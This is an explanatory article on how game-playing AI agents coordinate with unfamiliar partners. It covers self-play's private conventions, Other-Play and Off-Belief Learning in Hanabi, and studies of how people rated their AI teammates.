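# Game AI teammates as evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar people

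## What coordination with an unfamiliar partner requires

In game theory, a coordination problem arises when people could combine their actions in several ways that would suit them all, and they have to arrive at the same one. For example, two people walking towards each other down a narrow corridor pass without trouble if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Neither side is better, so each person only needs to know which side the other will choose. If they have never met and do not speak, they can't work this out from the shape of the corridor.

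AI systems that work with people face the same problem. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied it by teaming game-playing agents with people the agents had never played with. They have used the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked, the board game Diplomacy, shooters and Minecraft. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them.

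### Conventions

The corridor stops being a problem where people habitually keep right. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such habits in his book *Convention* (1969), and most later accounts start from his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in behaviour is a convention in some population if, whenever the situation recurs, everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to conform. People must also have roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and must want everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. The regularity must be arbitrary, in the sense that people would have wanted everyone to follow some incompatible alternative if nearly everyone had been following that instead. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right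 meets these conditions, but breathing doesn't because there is no alternative that people could have followed instead.

A convention can also give the two parties different jobs. When a phone call drops, the callers reconnect if one calls back and the other waits, but get a busy signal if both call.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of this definition. Tyler Burge, for instance, imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. People who study game agents mostly use a looser version of Lewis's idea. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) treats conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as any feature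 of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate. Speaking English and speaking French are two such features, and a bilingual partner can manage either. Some conventions also work better than others, so one perfectly coordinated team may score far more than another.

### How self-play produces private conventions

Most agents in the older studies used reinforcement learning. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. In a cooperative game, the score is normally a shared reward, a single number that all teammates receive and try to raise. The agent also needs partners to practise with, and the simplest way to provide them is self-play, which means training (or testing) an agent with copies of itself.

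Suppose two copies train in the corridor, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for a collision. At first each steps left or right about equally often. Then, by chance, the policy drifts to stepping right 52 per cent of the time. The partner is a copy, so it does the same. A step to the right now succeeds 52 times in 100 and a step to the left only 48. Learning makes the right-hand step slightly more likely, which raises its success rate further, and this continues until both copies always step right and score a perfect 1. A second training run, started from different random numbers, may drift the other way, so that its agents always step left and also score 1.

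Cross-play, which tests an agent with partners from separate training runs or other training methods, exposes a problem that neither score shows. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that swerve to avoid each other. If each training run settles on left or right at random, robots from separate runs crash half the time. More options make a match less likely. With ten interchangeable choices, as in the lever game of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, agents from separate runs match one time in ten.

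A stranger cannot deduce which way the agent will step from the rules and rewards, because these would stay the same if left and right were swapped throughout the corridor. Any argument for stepping right is therefore also an argument for stepping left. The agent's choice depends only on the history of its training run, which the stranger did not see. People often break such ties because a shared background makes one option stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling's well-known example was where to look for a friend you have lost in New York City. An agent that has learned a game only from its rules and scores has no such background.

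*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate what they do now with what they did before and will do later. Self-play produces something similar, a convention that only one agent follows.

Self-play had seemed like a general method because it succeeded in chess, Go and poker, where the players' interests are opposed. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show why that success need not carry over to cooperation. An opponent who departs from the expected play can only help the agent, but a partner who does so can ruin the plan. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play well and plans for a payoff of 3, but the person blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent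 counts on its partner to help reach a payoff of 8, but the person makes the other choice and both get 1.

The loss could be large in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They have a small stock of hints, each of which points out a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The best possible score is 25. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) took agents that scored 20 or more in two-player games with copies of themselves and paired them with one another. Scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost nothing, because agents from separate training runs had learned different meanings for the hints. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

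Plain self-play still has this weakness. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results for Overcooked V2, a harder version of a cooking game that researchers use as a test. On one kitchen layout, self-play agents average 145 points with their own training partners and minus 81 with agents from other runs of the same method. Agents that language models wrote as computer programs, and revised after trial games, largely avoided this loss. The models could test their programs only against copies, but were told to produce a policy that would work with partners from elsewhere. On the same layout, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with their own copies and 172 across separate runs. So an agent can learn from self-play feedback without relying on conventions that only its training partners share. The learner's goal matters, and probably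 also what it knows before it starts.

Ordinary self-play doesn't always end this way. Bard and colleagues tested a second learning method, called Rainbow, whose separate runs arrived at nearly identical strategies. They guessed that its very short memory left few strategies to choose from. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with each other as with their own copies. Driving plausibly leaves less room for private conventions to form than giving hints in Hanabi does.

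### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without first practicing together or agreeing on signals. Researchers use the term in both a strict and a loose sense, and it is easy to read too much into results that use the strict one.

Hu and colleagues introduced the strict sense, in which several designers agree on one training method, each trains an agent separately, and the agents then meet. Their example was self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have to deal with each other in traffic situations that no one has rehearsed. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the agreement stands in for the common approach that people tend to bring to such problems, while the separate training stands in for the fact that each person decides alone. They would limit the agreement to high-level ideas, because designers who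 could also share code or random seeds could agree in advance on an arbitrary choice such as "always step right", which would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

In the loose sense, an unfamiliar partner is anyone new, including people. Most readers will understand the phrase this way, and it is a much harder test. Chirra and colleagues treat good scores between agents from separate runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers. Agents from one method may all share a habit that no person has.

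Ad hoc teamwork is an older research programme that also deals with new partners. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. Stone's aim was an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem. The agent has not been able to arrange anything with its teammates beforehand. It cannot reprogram them, although its actions may influence what they do. Everyone shares an objective, though a teammate may also have other aims that do not conflict with it. The survey's running example is drop-in soccer, where some or all teammates are strangers. A player might pass to a fast stranger, assuming that fast players make good strikers.

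Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates have identical rewards. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes the two by the partner's training. In zero-shot coordination, the partner was trained by the same method as the agent, while in ad hoc play it may have been trained by any method or be a human. Treutlein and colleagues distinguish them by what the designer can change. The designer of an ad hoc agent has to work with whatever partners exist. If half of all robots swerve left and half swerve right, a newcomer that swerves has at best an even chance of avoiding a collision. In zero-shot coordination, the designer can choose the method for every robot and might have them all slow down instead, which works without any agreement about sides.

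Neither tradition deals neatly with the fact that human strangers sometimes share conventions. Chirra and colleagues note that Hanabi players often agree to use the H-Group conventions, a published system of hint meanings, and can then play together without having practised. Two drivers who have never met also rely on shared conventions. An agent joining people like these has to know their conventions as well as avoid private ones of its own.

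### Three questions to ask of a result

Studies of agents with human partners test whether the team scores well, whether the agent follows the conventions that people use, or whether people can tell what it intends. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others.

A team may score well because the agent is good at the game, even without much coordination. Carroll and colleagues made this objection to early successes by teams of people and AI agents in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. A low score is also hard to interpret. Fukushima and Puphal observe that a fall in score after a change of partner shows that some convention existed, but not what it was or whether people share it.

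One study of Hanabi measured reliance on conventions separately from the score, by comparing how often players' cards failed with how often they would have failed if the players had used only what the hints literally established. People's cards failed 26 percentage points less often than this literal prediction, and those of the most convention-reliant agent failed 22 percentage points less often. That agent averaged a score of 24.2 in games with its own kind, compared with 18.5 in the human games. The people belonged to a community that teaches its conventions, so the comparison does not describe casual players, but it still shows that playing well can differ from playing as people do.

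To describe how people read an agent's intentions, roboticists distinguish legibility from predictability. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it does. Predictability is how well the agent's behaviour matches what an observer who already knows its goal expects. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare them to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but an observer can't tell at first which object it is reaching for. If it first swings wide of the other object, its goal is clear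 sooner, but the movement is less predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also warns that exaggerated motion can make a robot more legible but less predictable.

In the corridor, a legible walker moves to one side well before it is necessary, so the other person can respond without knowing any local custom. Legibility can therefore partly replace a convention, provided that each partner watches the other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from the way people would settle a choice between identical cards, by looking at the card they mean to take and following each other's gaze. It trains agents to read one another's attention in a similar way.

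### Why games, and which partners

Games suit this research partly because the rules define success exactly, so nobody has to judge whether a team did well. An experimenter can also repeat a trial with one thing changed, as when Fukushima and Puphal compared altered and unaltered versions of an agent on the same 1,000 deals. Testing with simulated partners is fast, too. A turn of Hanabi takes about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, which helps because Bard and colleagues recommended at least 1,000 games for every team tested. However, all the players have the same goal under the rules, and people who work together outside a game can't assume that they do.

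The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the agent, but playing with a copy doesn't show how the agent would do with strangers. Other agents provide a better test. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) tests agents with two kinds of partner, those produced by the same method with different random seeds and those produced by other methods. Chirra and colleagues point out that making a pool of partners large and varied does not by itself make it resemble the partners an agent will meet in the real world.

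A human proxy is meant to close that gap. It is a model trained to imitate human players and take their place in training or testing. Carroll and colleagues built theirs for Overcooked from about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout. They used half of the games to make a practice partner for the agent and the other half to make a separate proxy for testing it. Some of these early models got stuck walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that made them take a random step. Dizdarević and colleagues used over 147,000 human games of Hanabi. They trained a model to predict the human players' moves, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for straying from the human style. The resulting proxies are strong and can play any number of games, but they represent a particular group of people, since all the recorded games came from one website whose players follow the H-Group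 conventions.

Testing with real people is slower and more expensive. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute rounds with different agents, for 7 dollars plus a bonus of up to 3. The researchers limited the agents to human speed and asked participants about trust, workload and how smoothly the team worked, none of which can be measured with a proxy. Bard and colleagues described the difficulties of such tests in 2019. Players get tired, and in online Hanabi they often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts the data. They also pick up cues outside the rules, such as where a partner is looking or how long a move takes.

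A few studies go beyond recruited participants and include paying players of commercial games. These players came to play, not to help with an experiment, and can leave whenever they like, so whether they choose to team up with the agent again is itself a result.

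## Hanabi agents trained not to invent private signals

Hanabi has two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. A hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile. The game ends when the piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for each card on the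 piles, up to 25, but zero if it has lost all three lives.

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content, and even beginners do this in their first game. Suppose your partner points out a single red card in your hand when nobody has played a red card yet. You know only that the card is red, but you might guess that it is a 1, because your partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

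Learning agents also read extra meaning into hints, but agents from separate training runs can settle on different meanings. This is why teams that mixed agents from different runs scored barely above zero in the Hanabi Challenge. Under the scoring rule, a team that misreads a few hints can lose all its lives and all its points. Bard and colleagues also tried to pair their agents with SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program. SmartBot crashed every time because the agents made moves it treated as impossible, and after some simple fixes the teams scored zero.

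### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a variant of the lever game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they both pull the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two copies that train together can learn to match on any lever. Matching on a 1-point lever scores more than matching on the 0.9-point lever, so in self-play they learn to choose one of the nine 1-point levers, and which one depends on chance. Agents from separate runs then match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

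Strangers should instead pull the 0.9 lever, which self-play never settles on. Nothing in the rules distinguishes the nine 1-point levers, so any strategy that both strangers could work out independently must give each of those levers the same probability. Let *q* be the probability of pulling the 0.9 lever, which leaves (1 − *q*)/9 for each of the others. If both players use this strategy, their expected score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. This is 0.11 when *q* is 0 and 0.9 when *q* is 1. The curve between those points is U-shaped, so no mixture does better than always pulling the 0.9 lever.

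This depends on the partner reasoning the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to play well with a population of self-play agents would spread its choices over the nine 1-point levers, because none of its partners ever pulls the tenth. Two people facing real levers might both pull the leftmost one, but the problem rules out cues like position.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, builds this reasoning into the agent's score. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards as they were. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever is not. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂, and let Φ be the set of symmetries. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest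 J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for those with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling φ. If the policy is to pull one particular 1-point lever, the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often, and the value is 1/9. If the policy is to pull the 0.9 lever, relabelling changes nothing and the value is 0.9.

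In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Swapping ranks would change the game, because cards must be played in order. In each training game, the colours are randomly rearranged for each agent separately, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. A hint still identifies the right cards, but an agent can't use "red" to mean "play your second card", because the colour its partner sees changes from game to game.

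Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the neural network's design and the random seed. Agents trained with SAD, a leading self-play method at the time, averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. Adding Other-Play raised their average with one another to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, they averaged 17.65 with one another without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Scores with their own copies stayed close to 24 throughout, so avoiding colour codes lowered those scores very little.

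The gain has not appeared in every rerun. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, adding Other-Play lowered the average cross-play scores of three learning methods. The score fell from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD and by about 1.6 points for each of the other two, though the statistical error is large enough that the two smaller drops could be due to chance. SAD on its own also scored far higher in this rerun than in the original experiments, perhaps because Hu and colleagues mixed different network designs and the rerun did not.

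Hu and colleagues tested the bots with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without any information about either. Each deck came up twice, once with each bot, and with a different person each time. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

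These averages include the points teams had scored in games where they lost their third life, which happened in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play bot and 85 per cent with the other bot. Under the published rules those games would have scored zero, so the averages could have been no higher than 13.75 and 3.75. The Other-Play bot was clearly the better partner, but its reported average was not far above the roughly 15 that Hu and colleagues mention for an earlier hand-written agent designed to play with people.

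The self-play bot looked promising before it played with people, averaging 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in random seed. A high cross-play score within one method therefore did not ensure that people could play with the agent.

### Off-Belief Learning

Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private signal. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour at all to mean "play your fifth card", and this meaning survives any rearrangement of the colours. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, dealt with such signals by controlling how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. Training goes as follows:

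1. Choose a base policy. At the start, this is a player who picks moves at random.
2. Work out what an agent should believe about its hidden cards if everyone had followed the base policy up to now.
3. Draw a possible hand from that belief and substitute it for the agent's real hand. In this imagined game, try an action, let the partner reply using the new policy as it currently stands, and estimate the final score.
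4. Adjust the new policy towards the actions that lead to the best scores over many imagined games.

The second step strips hints of their private meanings. The belief weights each possible hand by how likely it was to begin with and by how likely the base policy was to produce the actions the agent has seen. A random base policy is equally likely to produce those actions whatever the hand, so the second weight cancels out and only the facts remain. For example, if a game has just begun, your partner points out one green card in your hand, and you can see no other green cards, the chance that yours is playable is 30 per cent, because three of the ten green cards in the deck are 1s. A player who took the hint as an invitation to play the card would put the chance much higher.

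The result, called level 1, is grounded play, in which the agent infers from a partner's actions only what the rules guarantee they reveal. A level 1 agent still gives useful hints because its training treats only past moves as random and assumes its partner will act sensibly from now on. In k-level reasoning, an older approach, the first level learns to play with a partner who keeps acting at random, so it gains nothing by informing that partner.

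Hu and colleagues show the difference in a small guessing game. Alice sees whether the pet behind a barrier is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and gain half a point.

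- Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and score 10 with their own partners. About half of the pairs from separate runs have opposite codes and lose 10.
- Off-Belief agents remove the barrier and score 5, whichever run their partner came from.
- Agents trained to suit a random Bob simply end the game and take 1 point.

Hu and colleagues prove that, once the base policy and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices are fixed, training has only one correct outcome. The values can be worked out backwards from the end of the game, because the value of the last move depends only on the score and the value of each earlier move depends only on what follows it. Which convention the agents learn is therefore not a matter of chance. The proof requires players to move in turn. In the lever game, where both players move at once, there is no past action to reinterpret, and the method amounts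 to ordinary self-play.

Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 as the base policy. The agent interprets past actions as those of a partner who makes sensible moves and shares useful facts. If its partner passes up a move that looked good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner could see something wrong with it. Level 1 agents hint at colour or rank first depending on which is more likely to leave their partner with a playable card, so a level 2 agent can learn something from that choice. Level 3 interprets actions as those of level 2, and level 4 as those of level 3. This process brings conventions back, but separate runs derive nearly the same ones because they all start from the same grounded play.

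The researchers trained a bot to imitate the moves in 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena and used it as a stand-in for human partners. The table gives average scores out of 25, where a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Agent | With its own copies | With agents from separate runs | With the bot cloned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
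| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a pair can average almost 21 points without any conventions. Most of the later improvement came at level 2. In three-player games with the cloned bot, level 2 did best, averaging 14.09 compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. The best two-player average with the cloned bot was about 4 points below the 21.01 that the bot averaged with itself. The researchers thought that Off-Belief Learning would probably also beat Other-Play with real people, but this experiment had no human players.

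### Tests with proxies for experienced players

A bot that only imitates people is an unreliable test partner, because it has nothing to imitate when a game becomes unusual. Dizdarević and colleagues tried to fix this in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They first trained their human proxies to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then trained them further through self-play. In two-player games with copies of themselves, the models lost all their lives 11 to 18 per cent of the time before self-play and at most 0.1 per cent afterwards. The two-player proxies still predicted a person's exact move 63 per cent of the time in games they had not seen, which was 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the pure imitators. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

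Entrants to the challenge may train on only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. They register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games against the proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent to suit them.

Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games, averaged 21.04 in two-player games, the highest score among the methods the researchers first tried. An agent trained as a partner for a model that had imitated the 1,858 games was second, with 19.41. Other-Play averaged 13.91, plain self-play 10.16 and the imitation model 2.12. Other-Play's median was 19, far above its average, so it probably did well in most games and lost all its lives in many of the rest.

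With more human data, the order changed, and an agent trained to play with a model that had imitated the full set of games averaged 22.59, almost as much as the 22.76 that the proxies averaged among themselves. Knowing the partners' habits in detail therefore raised the average score by about a point and a half over Off-Belief Learning, but 1,858 games were too few to learn those habits with the methods tried.

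Off-Belief Learning scored within 2 points of the proxies' own average, closer than it had come to the cloned bot's average. One likely reason is that the proxies had been trained to recover from unfamiliar positions. If so, they may also be easier partners than the people they represent. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the proxies directly.

### Doing without known symmetries

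Other-Play can only shuffle labels that its designer knows to be interchangeable. The colours in Hanabi are easy to identify as interchangeable, but the symmetries of a kitchen or a road junction are less clear. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. Off-Belief Learning doesn't need them, but it needs a simulator that can continue the game from an imagined hand.

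Cui and colleagues avoided both requirements by returning to k-level reasoning, in which each level learns to play well with the level below. When they trained the levels one after another, each new level developed private signals with its unchanging partner. Level 5 agents averaged 22.77 with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. Training all the levels at the same time raised these averages to 23.47 and 23.16, nearly closing the gap, because private signals are hard to establish with a partner that keeps changing. A final agent, trained to play well with all the levels, averaged 16.59 with a bot trained to imitate human games, compared with 16.00 for level 4 of Off-Belief Learning.

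Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that ordinary self-play can be enough if training gives the agents a large bonus for keeping their choices random. They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first action, or both the second, they get 2 points. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either chooses the third, they get 1. Without the bonus, agents settle on the first or second action, and agents from separate runs average 0 points when paired. With a large enough bonus, every run learns to favour the third action. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, which removes the remaining randomness, and the pair gets 1 point every time.

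Forkel and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of learning, that in every game of this general type, all runs end in the same policy once the bonus is above some threshold, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. In Hanabi, a larger bonus than usual gave better cross-play scores than Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning or any other earlier specialised method. But agreement between runs doesn't guarantee good play. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced a very poor policy.

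### Solutions that clash

Even when a designer knows all the symmetries, Other-Play may have several best answers that don't work together. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They have no way to tell the levers apart at first, so they pull at random and match half the time. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they didn't, they pull at random again. Both plans have an expected score of 0.5, so Other-Play could produce either one. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected score is −0.5.

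Similarly, in Hanabi, most Other-Play agents signalled playable cards by rank, but one of the 12 in the original experiments used colour. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a rank-signalling partner and 4.05 with one that the researchers had steered towards colour.

Treutlein and colleagues proposed a fix in which each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that ranks highest on a shared scoring function. With 32 policies to choose from, this came close to the best possible result in the lever games. They were not satisfied with it because the shared function was a randomly generated neural network, and strangers can't agree in advance on something so arbitrary. They thought a natural preference, such as one for simplicity, might justify repeating a choice that had worked. In another of their games, Other-Play's best policies have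 one player change levers after a mismatch while the other stays put. Neither player is the obvious one to move, so it would be more sensible for both to choose at random, but Other-Play doesn't select that policy because its expected score is lower.

Earlier researchers concluded that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas but not code. This raised the worry that Other-Play agents might cooperate well only because they came from the same program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the game Yokai and kept the 11 whose agents played competently. Agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The worry was unfounded in this case, although the versions came from one team and covered only one game and one underlying learning method.

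### Conventions that people already use

Avoiding private signals can also mean ignoring signals that people share. If a person points out a card to mean "play this", a level 1 agent may wait for another hint before it acts. The higher levels of Off-Belief Learning recover some of these meanings, which is probably why their scores with the cloned bot rose from 13.56 to 16.76. But they can recover only meanings that follow from grounded play. If a group of players could just as well have settled on a different meaning, an agent has to learn the actual one from them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Off-Belief Learning also doesn't capture how people discard cards in ways their partners can easily predict, or how they adapt to each other during a game.

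The obvious alternative is to train on human games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two such agents with real players who had not met them before, including experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience. The researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before moving, longer when the choice was less clear, so that people could not easily tell which partners were machines. Both agents did better than the experts at playing with a wide range of strangers. Advanced players rarely choose the two-player version and mostly play with people they know, so these games were unusual for the experts. When the partner was an expert, other experts did clearly better than the agents, although each of these comparisons used a small number of games.

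## How people rated their Hanabi partners

Researchers usually judge a Hanabi agent by its score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared scores with players' opinions of their partners. People played with the leading learned agent and the leading hand-written agent of the time, then rated both.

The learned agent was trained with Other-Play, the colour-shuffling method, and the hand-written agent was SmartBot. When paired with copies of themselves, they averaged about 24 and 23 points respectively. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it because, unlike SmartBot, it was designed to play with unfamiliar partners.

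### The single-blind experiment

Twenty-nine adults took part by video call, in sessions of about two hours. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. In this single-blind experiment, participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers varied the order of the agents. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50, so players had some reason to care about points.

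After each game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent", from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. They also rated their experience with Hanabi. The researchers classed the 19 people who rated their experience 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but results varied too widely between people to show that the agents were equally good partners. Over three games, with a maximum total of 75 points, one participant scored 57 more with SmartBot than with the Other-Play agent. The people with the next four largest differences all scored higher with the Other-Play agent. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people were learning. Teams kept their points even when they lost all three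 lives, so the averages could also hide a difference in how often games ended that way.

The ratings were much less evenly matched. In the final comparison, participants as a group favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, better at playing and better at understanding the game. The eighth question, about mental workload, showed no clear difference. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that all 29 people preferred SmartBot, but the preference was not unanimous in the published results.

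Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the Other-Play agent. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them totalled 70 points in three games with that agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants showed a clear preference on trust only in the final comparison, when they had to choose between the two agents. When they rated their distrust after each game, neither which agent they had played with nor their own experience made a significant difference.

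### What players complained about

One participant said of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". After it ignored several hints, the same person no longer saw the point of working with it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another participant found SmartBot "dumb but workable", but thought the Other-Play agent knew the rules and didn't play like a teammate. A third blamed the agent's play for a headache. Some people gave up on cooperating with it, which helps to explain the workload result, because playing takes little mental effort once you stop trying to coordinate.

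Experts disliked the Other-Play agent more than novices did, although the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The gap was more than one standard deviation on four statements about teamwork, comfort, whether the player understood the agent's intentions and whether the agent understood the player's. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner behaves unpredictably. Experienced players also often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, but the experiment allowed neither.

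The researchers took the scores as further support for this explanation, because experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot but not in games with the other agent. However, the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than with the other.

### Predicting preferences from games without people

The experiment used only one learned and one hand-written agent, so it could not show which features of their play mattered. In 2025, researchers from the same laboratory and elsewhere published a larger study with 241 participants. They first measured how Hanabi agents behaved without any people involved, then collected people's opinions of the agents as teammates and looked for correlations between the agents' behavior and those opinions.

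Three measures of an agent's own behaviour predicted people's preferences better than the human-AI team's final score did: the diversity of its actions, its performance on a test of strategic dominance, and how well it teamed up with other AI agents. A move is dominated if the player had another option that was never worse and sometimes better. In Hanabi, dominated moves include those that needlessly lose a playable card or a life, and people gave lower ratings to agents that made them.

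This finding undermines an assumption behind the 2021 experiment. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, had expected people to prefer the learned agent because "generally we'll like something better if we do well". The finding also suggests that designers could screen out some unpopular agents before recruiting anyone to play with them. They couldn't screen only by success with other AI agents, since the Other-Play agent was the best available on that measure in 2021. The correlation also doesn't show that removing an agent's dominated moves would make people like it.

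### A person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent

Neither experiment shows how an artificial partner compares with a human one. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. Piers follows rules derived from human play, and Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers.

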